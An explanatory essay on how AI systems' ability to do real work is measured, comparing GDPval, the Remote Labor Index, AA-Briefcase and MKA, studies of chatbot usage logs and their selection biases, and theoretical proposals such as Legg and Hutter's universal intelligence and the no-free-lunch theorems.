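Statistical correction can't supply results for kinds of work that nobody has tested. Some researchers therefore choose the work first, usually paid work, and then look for a way to grade it. Benchmark designers normally start with grading and keep the tasks that are easy to grade. Payment shows that a task matters to at least one person. The amount paid can also serve as a weight, since a $5,000 project can reasonably count for more than a $50 one.

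The drawback is that people have to do much of the grading. A program marks a multiple-choice answer instantly, but a lawyer may need an hour to judge a contract, and a second lawyer may disagree. Two research groups used human graders in October 2025 and got very different results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% against human professionals on GDPval, but it completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

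### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark from the top down, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. GPT-4o labeled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

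They then recruited people from these occupations, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten. The recruits averaged 14 years of experience. Each wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consisted of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product. An industrial engineer, for example, described tasks about redesigning a workplace from measured drawings so that people would walk less. At least three people reviewed every task, and a language model flagged any that looked as if it would take only five minutes.

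The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, which take humans a median of 5 hours. These 220 tasks involve 26 of the 41 O*NET work activities, but only 208 of 1,470 specific O*NET tasks (presumably those listed for the 44 occupations).

To grade a model, professionals from the same occupation compare its work with the human's without being told which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

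Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the best result at launch. Graders judged its work as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. This is not the share of tasks it could do, since two equally good professionals compared in the same way would each score about 50%, or somewhat more with ties.

Work that loses a comparison can also still be usable. When other professionals re-examined a sample of the work on which GPT-5 lost, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, this suggests that no more than about 18% of its work was unfit for use.

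Graders often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues count a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement between two graders as

agreement = 1 − |first grade − second grade|.

Graders agreed 71% of the time on average, whereas two graders who chose winners by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. A model's average score over many comparisons can still be fairly stable, but random grading errors pull scores towards 50%, which raises a weak model's score.

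The tasks also come with most of the context a worker would normally have to find, as Burnham noted. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Remote Labor Index: projects that freelancers had already sold

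For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected finished freelance projects instead of asking people to write tasks. The benchmark is a joint effort of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and excluded about twenty that didn't suit a standardised test. For the rest, they posted jobs offering to buy samples of freelancers' past work.

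They recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects, paying an average of $41 per project. After further filtering and the addition of a few dozen projects from elsewhere, the benchmark has 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories. One project is to make five short animations of a pair of earbuds with replaceable batteries, and another is to design six furniture layouts for an apartment, with detailed plans for the best one. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

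Three evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the AI passes. It passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

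Manus was the best agent at launch, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%, or two projects. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, so weighting by price would cut its score to 1.2%.

A difference of four projects is too small to rank agents reliably. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' work directly, and converted the results into *Elo ratings*. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The human freelancers' rating was fixed at 1,000, and Manus was rated 509. Newer models generally ranked above older ones, although nearly all failed nearly every project.

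Evaluators agreed on the automation-rate judgments 94.4% of the time. That is well above GDPval's 71%, but chance agreement is high when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. A check by two of the paper's authors is better evidence. They graded 50 randomly chosen cases and found no successful work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that wrong rejections make up at most 5.8% of cases. Even at that limit, Manus's true automation rate would be only about 8%.

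### Why two samples of paid digital work differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best system at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The scoring rules probably don't explain the gap. Both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a person's, and the Remote Labor Index is more lenient in one respect. Its evaluators may pass work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's if a client would still accept it, while such work would lose on GDPval.

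The kind of product is a more likely explanation. Mazeika and colleagues classified the projects in both benchmarks and found that most of theirs fall outside software, research and writing. GDPval concentrates on those areas, though it includes some audio, video and design files. A model can check a report by rereading it, but it has to watch an animation to check it. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed to notice and fix their mistakes in such projects. Some submitted 8-second videos when the brief asked for 8 minutes, or drew the same house inconsistently from different angles. About 18% of the submissions had corrupted or unusable files. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

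A difference in the mix of tasks could produce most of the gap by itself. Suppose a model succeeds at 42% of document tasks and 1% of multimedia tasks. If documents make up 95% of one benchmark and 2% of another, and multimedia tasks make up the rest, the model scores about 40% on the first and 2% on the second. Nobody has measured these two rates on a common set of tasks, so this example shows only that the two benchmark results are compatible.

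Task length may also affect performance. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks that took people under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The software around the model also had some effect. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index with a command-line setup and 0.8% when it operated a computer through the screen.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This is selection on the outcome, and it lowers the score. The effect is modest if all 64 Upwork categories count equally, since perfect results in the three excluded writing categories would add less than 5 points. It could be larger if categories were weighted by their number of jobs.

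A company that mostly needs reports should therefore give GDPval more weight, and one that commissions animations should look at the Remote Labor Index. The launch scores for both benchmarks are from 2025 models, which newer models have since overtaken. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, still uses the GDPval tasks, but it reports Elo ratings, which can't be compared with the original 47.6%.

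### Putting back the missing context

Later benchmarks make models search for the information that GDPval's requests usually supply. Artificial Analysis released one of these, AA-Briefcase, in June 2026. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), it has 91 tasks in four invented projects, each set over several weeks at a company. Experts from firms such as Google and McKinsey wrote them over several months. The models get nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other.

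The score is an Elo rating that Artificial Analysis calculates from three parts. The first is a checklist of whether the work meets each requirement, including some that appear only in the files. For the other two, a grader compares the work with another model's, once for the quality of its analysis and once for its presentation.

Claude Fable 5 led at launch, but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements. Some of the difficulty comes from having to search through files. The stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the instructions, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Checks that need more files may also be harder in other ways, so searching may not explain the whole difference.

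Newer models have since taken the lead. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a leaderboard that includes models from November 2026, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with a rating of 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1781. These ratings only compare the models with one another, so the leader might now complete 5% of the tasks or 50%.

The projects are also less continuous than they look. A model starts each task without the work it submitted for earlier ones, so it never has to deal with the consequences of mistakes it made earlier in the project. No colleague answers its questions either. A task could represent the dispute between sales and production as a folder of angry messages, and the model could propose a settlement, but nobody would have to accept it.

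Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA), from November 2026, restores a different kind of context. Its 200 tasks require a model to interpret technical drawings, maps or medical scans. In one, the model has to check the plans of a five-storey building against its section and façade drawings and report any doors or windows that don't match. Experts from 83 occupations helped write the tasks, each of which would take a professional three to eight hours.

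Each task has a checklist of about 70 weighted criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) explains that the main score counts only the harder ones:

score = weight of the harder criteria met / total weight of the harder criteria.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 53%. *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) gives higher scores of 73.3% for Fable and 71.9% for Carbon, presumably because it includes the easier criteria. Google's report treats the gap between Fable and Carbon as noise.

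An AI model does the grading. Google found that human experts agreed with it 96% of the time, according to IT之家's *谷歌联合 Artificial Analysis 推出 MKA 基准测试*, a Chinese news report on the launch. That figure is for individual yes-or-no criteria, which are easier to agree on than the overall quality of a piece of work.

Companies with a commercial interest in the results made several of these benchmarks. OpenAI and Google tested models that they sell, and *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) presented Gemini 4 Carbon's results along with Google's new test. A competitor's model came first on both GDPval and MKA, which is evidence against crude favouritism. A developer could still favour its own products more subtly, by choosing kinds of work that its models do well or by emphasising cost. Carbon was about six times cheaper per task than Fable. Google's influence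 on the MKA scores is limited because the judge is an OpenAI model and Artificial Analysis runs the test and keeps the tasks private. Artificial Analysis's own investors include the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, according to a disclosure in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

### Partial credit and finished work

The 57% on MKA and the 3% on AA-Briefcase measure different things. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), a Polish news article from Spider's Web, points out that the MKA score is the average share of requirements met, not the share of projects completed without error. If all projects count equally, a model that averages 57% could have a full-completion rate anywhere from 0% to 57%. The rate would be 0% if the model met 57% of the requirements on every project, and 57% if it completed 57% of the projects perfectly and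 met no requirements on the rest.

Long checklists push full completion towards the bottom of this range. Suppose that a model has the same independent chance p of meeting each of n criteria. Then

chance of full completion = pⁿ.

If a task has 70 criteria and errors are independent, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time completes fewer than 3% of tasks, and one that meets each 99% of the time completes about half. Real errors tend to cluster in the same tasks, which makes full completion more common than this calculation implies. A model that fully completes only 3% of tasks could therefore still meet almost every criterion. That isn't the case for AA-Briefcase, where no model met more than half of the requirements on 31 tasks. But the announcement gives no figures for human professionals, who might also miss some items on such long lists.

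Checklists can also be too generous, because nobody can list every error in advance. In its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication.

Partly successful work has value if someone reviews it, but the review takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time needed when a professional tries the model once and redoes any unsatisfactory work:

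expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human time,

where w is the model's win rate. On GDPval, the human time averaged 404 minutes and the review 109. Ignoring the model's few minutes, it saves time only if w is above 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would slow the professional down. GPT-5 would make the work 1.12 times as fast, although it produced its own version 90 times as fast as a person. The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

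### How far each benchmark is a sample

All four benchmarks require a product that can be saved as a file, and they depend on people who are willing and able to share their work. A freelancer can't sell a project that belongs to a client, and an expert inventing a task for GDPval may choose a tidy, easily explained one. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded teamwork, contact with clients, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation.

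As in older benchmarks, these exclusions probably raise scores, while choosing difficult tasks lowers them. GDPval's reviewers checked for trivial tasks, the Remote Labor Index omits writing, and the main MKA score leaves out the easier criteria. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the remaining bias could raise or lower scores.

GDPval comes closest to a proper survey in how it selects occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues applied a stated rule to official statistics, so anyone can see which occupations had no chance of being included. But within an occupation, the tasks come from selected volunteers, and nobody knows how likely each task was to be included. Each occupation also has the same number of tasks, however many people work in it. Weighting occupations by their total wages could correct for the equal task counts, but not for how the tasks were chosen.

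The Remote Labor Index covers 36% of Upwork's categories. Its projects took 28.9 hours on average, which matches the average for 275 jobs done by a random sample of 60 freelancers. This is a useful check, but projects that take equally long can still differ in what they require. MKA deliberately samples work with complicated visual files, so its scores are weak evidence of how often such work occurs.

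AA-Briefcase is closer to four case studies than to a sample of 91 tasks, since tasks in the same project share files and a setting. Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the number of tasks by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of tasks per cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With about 23 tasks per project and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 91 tasks give about as much information as 17 independent ones. They would still represent only the kinds of project that the experts decided to write.

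An organisation with good records can draw a random sample of its own work. The hospital considering a model for discharge letters could draw 50 of last year's letters at random and have doctors judge the model's versions against the originals. Its margin of error would be at most about 14 percentage points, and it would need no assumptions about how the letters resemble a benchmark's tasks. The hospital can do this because it keeps the letters and the patient files they were based on. It could not sample how its nurses calmed frightened patients in the same way, because it has no comparable record of that work.

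## Records of real use as a sample of tasks

The requests people send to AI companies' models are a far larger record of tasks than the hospital's. ChatGPT alone was receiving about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Drawing tasks from these requests would remove the benchmark designer's filters, since any task someone had asked a model to do would qualify, with or without an answer key. But users would then be choosing the tasks, and they have their own reasons for asking a model some things and not others.

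### How a log study works

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues picked one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations drawn at random from OpenAI's consumer plans. A program removed names and other identifying details. A language model then sorted each message by topic and by whether it seemed to be for work. The model also read up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, saw only the totals, not the messages.

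Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, applied a similar method to 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had in 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot. GPT-4o matched each conversation twice to whichever of 332 work activities from an earlier release of O*NET applied, once for the user's goal and once for what the chatbot did. For example, if someone asks how to fix a dishwasher, the user's goal is a repair, but the chatbot only explains how to do it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had none in common. Requests about a kind of work are therefore weak evidence that the model performs it.

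The sorting is also imprecise. Human annotators agreed with one another at 0.51 and with the model at 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to unclear boundaries between activities. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports agreement of 0.55 for a classifier of users' intentions. Only 35% of the messages this classifier labeled as purely expressive were labeled correctly. Errors this large can badly distort the share of a small category.

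### What people ask for

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the latest edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously, instead of for one week as before, and classified them by what they produced. The Anthropic figures below cover Claude's chat product and Cowork, an agent for office tasks, but not the programming agent Claude Code. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, mostly with samples from February 2026.

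| Product | Work or personal use | Most common uses | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT consumer plans | 27% work | Practical guidance, information and writing (nearly 80% together) | 4.2% programming |
| M365 Copilot Chat | 82–89% work | Looking up information and editing text (almost 60% together) | 14% technical help |
| Claude chat and Cowork | 35% personal on weekdays, nearly 50% at weekends | Explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%), guidance (11%) | About a sixth code and technical work |

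ChatGPT and Claude clearly attract different requests, although the categories differ too much for exact comparison. Chatterji and colleagues compare their figure for programming, 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, with the 33% of work-related Claude conversations reported in an earlier Anthropic study. Part of the gap arises because the ChatGPT figure includes personal messages and the Claude figure doesn't. But even among work-related ChatGPT messages, technical help of every kind accounted for only about 10%.

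The tasks in the ChatGPT logs are very different from those in agent benchmarks, where computing dominates. In about two thirds of the writing requests, users ask the model to change text they supply, and one message in ten is a request for tutoring or teaching.

However, logs and benchmarks leave out some of the same work, so combining them wouldn't cover it. Counts and colleagues estimate that handling objects and general physical activity make up 23% of American labour, and they found effectively none of it in the Copilot logs. They also estimate that activities missing from each industry's logs make up 36.6% of the work in banking, 46.9% in consulting and 56.7% in manufacturing. Their example from banking is negotiating contracts, and Hudson found no public benchmark for negotiation either.

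These estimates are rough. An activity counted as present only if it made up at least 0.05% of an industry's sample, or about nine conversations out of 17,500, so a "missing" activity may just be rare. Editing also looks heavily overrepresented in the logs, probably because the job data from O*NET list it as an official activity for only a few occupations, although most office workers edit text.

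### How requests get into the logs

Usage logs contain requests only from people who use the product, and those people are not a cross-section of workers. Nearly half of the ChatGPT messages sent by adults came from people under 26. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users. Only 12% of them were women, and roughly 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers by Anthropic's count (Wang and colleagues give 7.6%). Some of this imbalance may come from who answers surveys, but computing tasks make up a similarly large share of Claude's use.

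People also choose which parts of their work to bring to a chatbot. Managers made up 23% of Anthropic's respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers mostly use Claude for something other than managing. Many respondents named judgment and managing people as things AI can't do. An operations manager who thinks a chatbot is useless for a dispute between sales and production won't describe the dispute to one, so it never appears in the logs. The respondents may be right about what AI can't do, but logs can't show whether they are if hardly anyone tries.

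People also bring consequential tasks to Claude. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations through its own analysis tool (Anthropic, 2026). One group, at Stanford University, found that over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

Privacy rules and contracts remove further requests. Chatterji and colleagues left out business, enterprise and education plans, users under 18, people who hadn't logged in, deleted conversations, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. A lawyer with confidential files has good reason to refuse. Counts and colleagues cover corporate customers, but they exclude educational institutions and data that Microsoft isolates within the European Union. They also publish only totals that combine at least five users from five customers, so a task unique to one firm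 can't appear.

Finally, the interface affects what people ask and how. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds in Claude's chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. Tasks can also move from one product to another. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. Someone who saw only the ChatGPT logs might conclude that people were using AI less for programming.

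### When users stop submitting tasks that fail

Suppose 1,000 people each have one task they would like to give a model every month. 500 of them want it to edit a text, which it does successfully 90% of the time, and the other 500 want it to analyse a spreadsheet, which it does successfully 40% of the time. Anyone whose task fails stops submitting it.

| Month | Editing requests | Spreadsheet requests | Measured success |
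|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 65% |
| 2 | 450 | 200 | 75% |
| 3 | 405 | 80 | 82% |

Measured success rises by 17 percentage points while the model stays the same. The model still succeeds on 65% of the tasks that the 1,000 people would like to delegate. The falling number of requests is a warning sign here, but in a growing product, requests from new users would hide the decline.

Conversely, measured success can fall when a model improves. Suppose a new version succeeds at 92% of editing tasks and 60% of spreadsheet tasks, and everyone hears about it and tries again. Measured success is then 76%, which is lower than in the third month, although the new version is better at both tasks.

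Reporting each task type separately solves the problem in this example, because the model's success rates stay at 90% and 40%. But that depends on every spreadsheet being equally hard. If the model always solved the same 200 spreadsheets and always failed the other 300, the logged success rate on spreadsheets would be 100% from the second month on.

Some evidence suggests that real users choose tasks in this way. For each work activity, Tomlinson and colleagues measured how often Copilot could help with at least a moderate part of it. This measure correlated at 0.64 with the logarithm of the activity's share of use. They conclude that users have discovered where AI helps most. If so, the logs have a selection bias. But the correlation could also arise because people ask for help more often with activities they do more often.

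PPC Land reports that in the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's index, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for task type, model, country and use case. The longer-term users may have learned to write better requests, or to avoid requests that fail. People who got poor results may also have given up before six months.

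### Using logs as weights

Logs are more reliable evidence of how often people delegate each kind of task. The reweighting formula uses these frequencies, and the model's success rate on each kind can come from a separate test. But the weighted score depends on which log is used. Suppose a model solves 60% of programming tasks and 85% of everything else. Its weighted score is 84% if programming's share is 4.2%, as in ChatGPT's logs, and 77% if it is 33%, as in the earlier Claude study.

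The mix of tasks in a record of real use also depends on whether each conversation counts equally or is weighted by its amount of text. Among work-related Claude conversations, one that builds an app uses more than three times as much text as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as much as the median. Weighting by text would therefore count the app at least 15 times as heavily as the explanation.

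Neither unit necessarily matches the time people spend on their work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time. In Claude Code, the share was 48.1%. The scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

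Weights also go out of date. On April 14, just before the American filing deadline, tax requests to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May. In M365 Copilot, editing and refining text grew from less than 22% of requests to 28.5% between June and September 2025. A company that uses a log to weight benchmark scores should check which season and year the log covers.

### How researchers infer success from a conversation

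The most direct sign of success is a rating from the user, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. But few users give one, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. For this reason, Tomlinson and colleagues drew 100,000 rated conversations as a separate sample and based most of their analysis on an ordinary random sample.

Follow-up messages are another sign of whether an answer was good. Chatterji and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the quality of an exchange with the help of the next two messages, since "thanks, that works" suggests a good answer and a repeated question a bad one. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that by mid-2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression, such as chat about feelings, but only about two to one for technical help and multimedia.

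Those ratios mean that a change in topics can alter overall quality without any change in the model, though the effect was probably small in this case. At two to one, 67% of the judged exchanges are good, compared with 80% at four to one, so a fall of seven points in technical help's share of messages would raise the overall figure by only about one point. Abandonment within a topic could have a larger effect, but follow-up messages are a poor way to detect it, because a person who gives up and a person who copies the answer and gets on with work both leave no message.

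A third method is to have a model read the whole conversation and judge whether the AI did what the user wanted. Tomlinson and colleagues compared such judgments with thumbs ratings and found a correlation above 0.75 across work activities. But for individual conversations, a later check that they cite found that the model's agreement with people was only 0.29 and 0.12, and people's agreement with each other was only 0.25. Both results can hold because random errors largely cancel in an average over many conversations. Averaging doesn't remove errors that users and the model share, such as when both approve a contract clause that reads well but would later fail in court.

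Anthropic's January 2026 index used Claude's judgments to estimate how success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that success on requests sent by other software fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. Success on these requests reached 50% at about 3.5 hours, while in the chat product it would not fall to 50% until about 19 hours. Anthropic says the gap exists because people in a chat can correct the model as it goes. The 19-hour figure is therefore for a person and a model working together, on tasks the person thought worth trying.

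Claude also estimated how long the tasks would take. METR, another of the outside groups, checked estimates of this kind against known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found a correlation. This supports using the estimates to tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but Claude's guesses could still be consistently too high or too low.

### Public collections of prompts

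Most outside researchers have no access to company logs, so they rely on public collections. *WildChat* contains conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models and whose users agreed to publication. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), for example, uses the Australian part of WildChat.

Company researchers also depend on WildChat, so much of the checking in this field rests on one convenience sample. Because nobody may read the private messages, Chatterji and colleagues tested their classifiers on WildChat, and Counts and colleagues used it to develop their categories of user intent. Anthropic warns that WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Anthropic's outside partners tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Such errors are hard to catch because the researchers can't read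 the conversations behind a category.

Chatbot Arena collects both prompts and judgments. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. Since both models answer the same request, a hard request doesn't count against only one of them, as it might in a comparison of two companies' logs. The votes rank the models but don't measure how good each model is, because the winning answer may still be wrong. The ranking also covers only the requests visitors choose to type on a site for comparing chatbots, and only the qualities they can judge by reading two answers.

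### When current requests are the right population

Someone who runs an AI product can reply that the product has to handle the requests it receives and no others. Tomlinson and colleagues make a related criticism of occupational benchmarks, whose hand-made tasks "may not represent the true distribution of AI usage".

The reply is right for a decision about present users. A company choosing between two versions of a model could take a random sample of last month's requests, run both versions on them and have people grade the answers, as the hospital could with its letters. The test works best with the first request in each conversation, because later messages respond to what the old version wrote.

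Records of past use become a weaker sample of tasks once a new version of a model is on sale, because users change what they ask and the records may contain few examples of what they try next. In the Bing Copilot study, 20 kinds of user goal accounted for 75% of activity in the first month, while 28 did in the last month, less than a year later. In a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25% in seven months.

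The reply doesn't help a bank that wants to know how much of its total work a model could do. Suppose the model succeeded at 80% of the work in activities that appear in the banking logs. The missing activities make up 36.6% of the bank's work, so the model's overall success rate could be from 51% to 87%. To narrow that range, the bank would have to give the model tasks that its employees haven't been delegating, including ones they expect the model to fail.

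## Which population of tasks the sample should represent

The bank can ask how much of its work a model could do because that work is a definite population of tasks. A sample is biased only relative to a population, so the same benchmark can represent one population well and another badly. GPQA's questions may be a fair sample of hard science questions with short answers, but they are a poor sample of what a chemist does in a week. People who disagree about whether a benchmark misleads may have different populations in mind.

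Some researchers have tried to define the population mathematically, so that it doesn't depend on any particular job or culture. Others start from the work that people do or want done, and then have to decide how much each piece of it counts.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes the broadest proposal. It describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives actions from the agent and returns observations and rewards, such as chess or a game of guessing how coins will land. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program can simulate, provided that its total reward never exceeds 1.

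There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more:

intelligence of agent π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment. K is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts about 1,000 times as much as one with a complexity of 20.

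They justify these weights with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Giving simple environments more weight likewise rewards agents that expect simple patterns.

Under this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score because it can only play chess. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

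This population has an advantage over any list of jobs, because a researcher could in principle sample it by generating programs at random. But nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test is not straightforward.

The weights also favour environments that few people care about. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. A simulation of the dispute between sales and production would surely take more than 1,000 bits (the length of 125 characters of text), so its weight would be less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but objects to the appeal to Occam's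 razor. Even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that simple tasks matter more.

### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so complexity depends on the reference machine. Switching machines adds at most the length of a translation program to an environment's complexity, but a 20-bit translator can change the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admit that switching machines can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

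Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how large the effect can be. They consider AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the weights it is built for. If AIXI's first action is to go left, they construct an environment that gives no reward to agents that start by going left and full reward to all others. They then switch to a different machine, whose weights give this environment 99% of the total. AIXI now scores at most 1%, and an agent that starts by going right scores at least 99%. They also prove that any strategy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, scores close to the top under some choice of weights.

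These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, so the proofs don't show that an ordinary choice of machine would reverse a ranking. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking for a stable set of weights based on how easily machines simulate one another, but found that no such weights exist. Anyone who uses the formula still has to choose the weights and defend them.

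### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorems

Giving every problem the same weight might seem to avoid the choice, at least when the number of problems is finite. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, work out the consequences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with breakfast. Each morning, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories:

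| Correct predictions | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 |
| 0 of 3 | 1 |

The table is the same for every method of prediction. Someone who expects each day to be like the last is right half the time on average, and so is someone who expects each day to be different from the last.

The reason is that when every sequence of tasty and bad days has equal weight, past days are no evidence about the next one. After two tasty days, a tasty third day and a bad one have the same weight, and after 99 tasty days, the chance that the next bowl is tasty is still 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that equal weights amount to assuming that learning is impossible. By the same reasoning, if every pattern of successes and failures were equally likely, a model's success on 1,000 benchmark tasks would be no evidence about the next one, however similar the tasks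 were.

Real-world data have more structure than data drawn with equal weight on every possible dataset. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) points out that real datasets compress well, whereas almost all data drawn with equal weights do not, because there are too few short descriptions to cover them. Of all possible files of a given length, a compression program can shorten fewer than one in 500,000 by 20 bits or more.

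For problems that involve searching for the best value of a function, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which all search methods perform equally well on average across a set of equally weighted problems. Rearranging the values in any problem must give another problem in the set. A set that includes finding the lowest point of a smooth valley, for example, must also include every scrambled version of that valley. Igel and Toussaint report that sets of practical interest are unlikely to meet this condition.

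In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) gives all problems equal weight as a mathematical tool, without claiming that they are equally likely. He warns that showing the real weights to be unequal isn't enough to choose a method, because a method does well only if it suits the problems it is used on. So the structure of the world makes it possible to predict performance on untested tasks, but whoever makes the prediction still has to say which tasks they are and why the tested ones resemble them.

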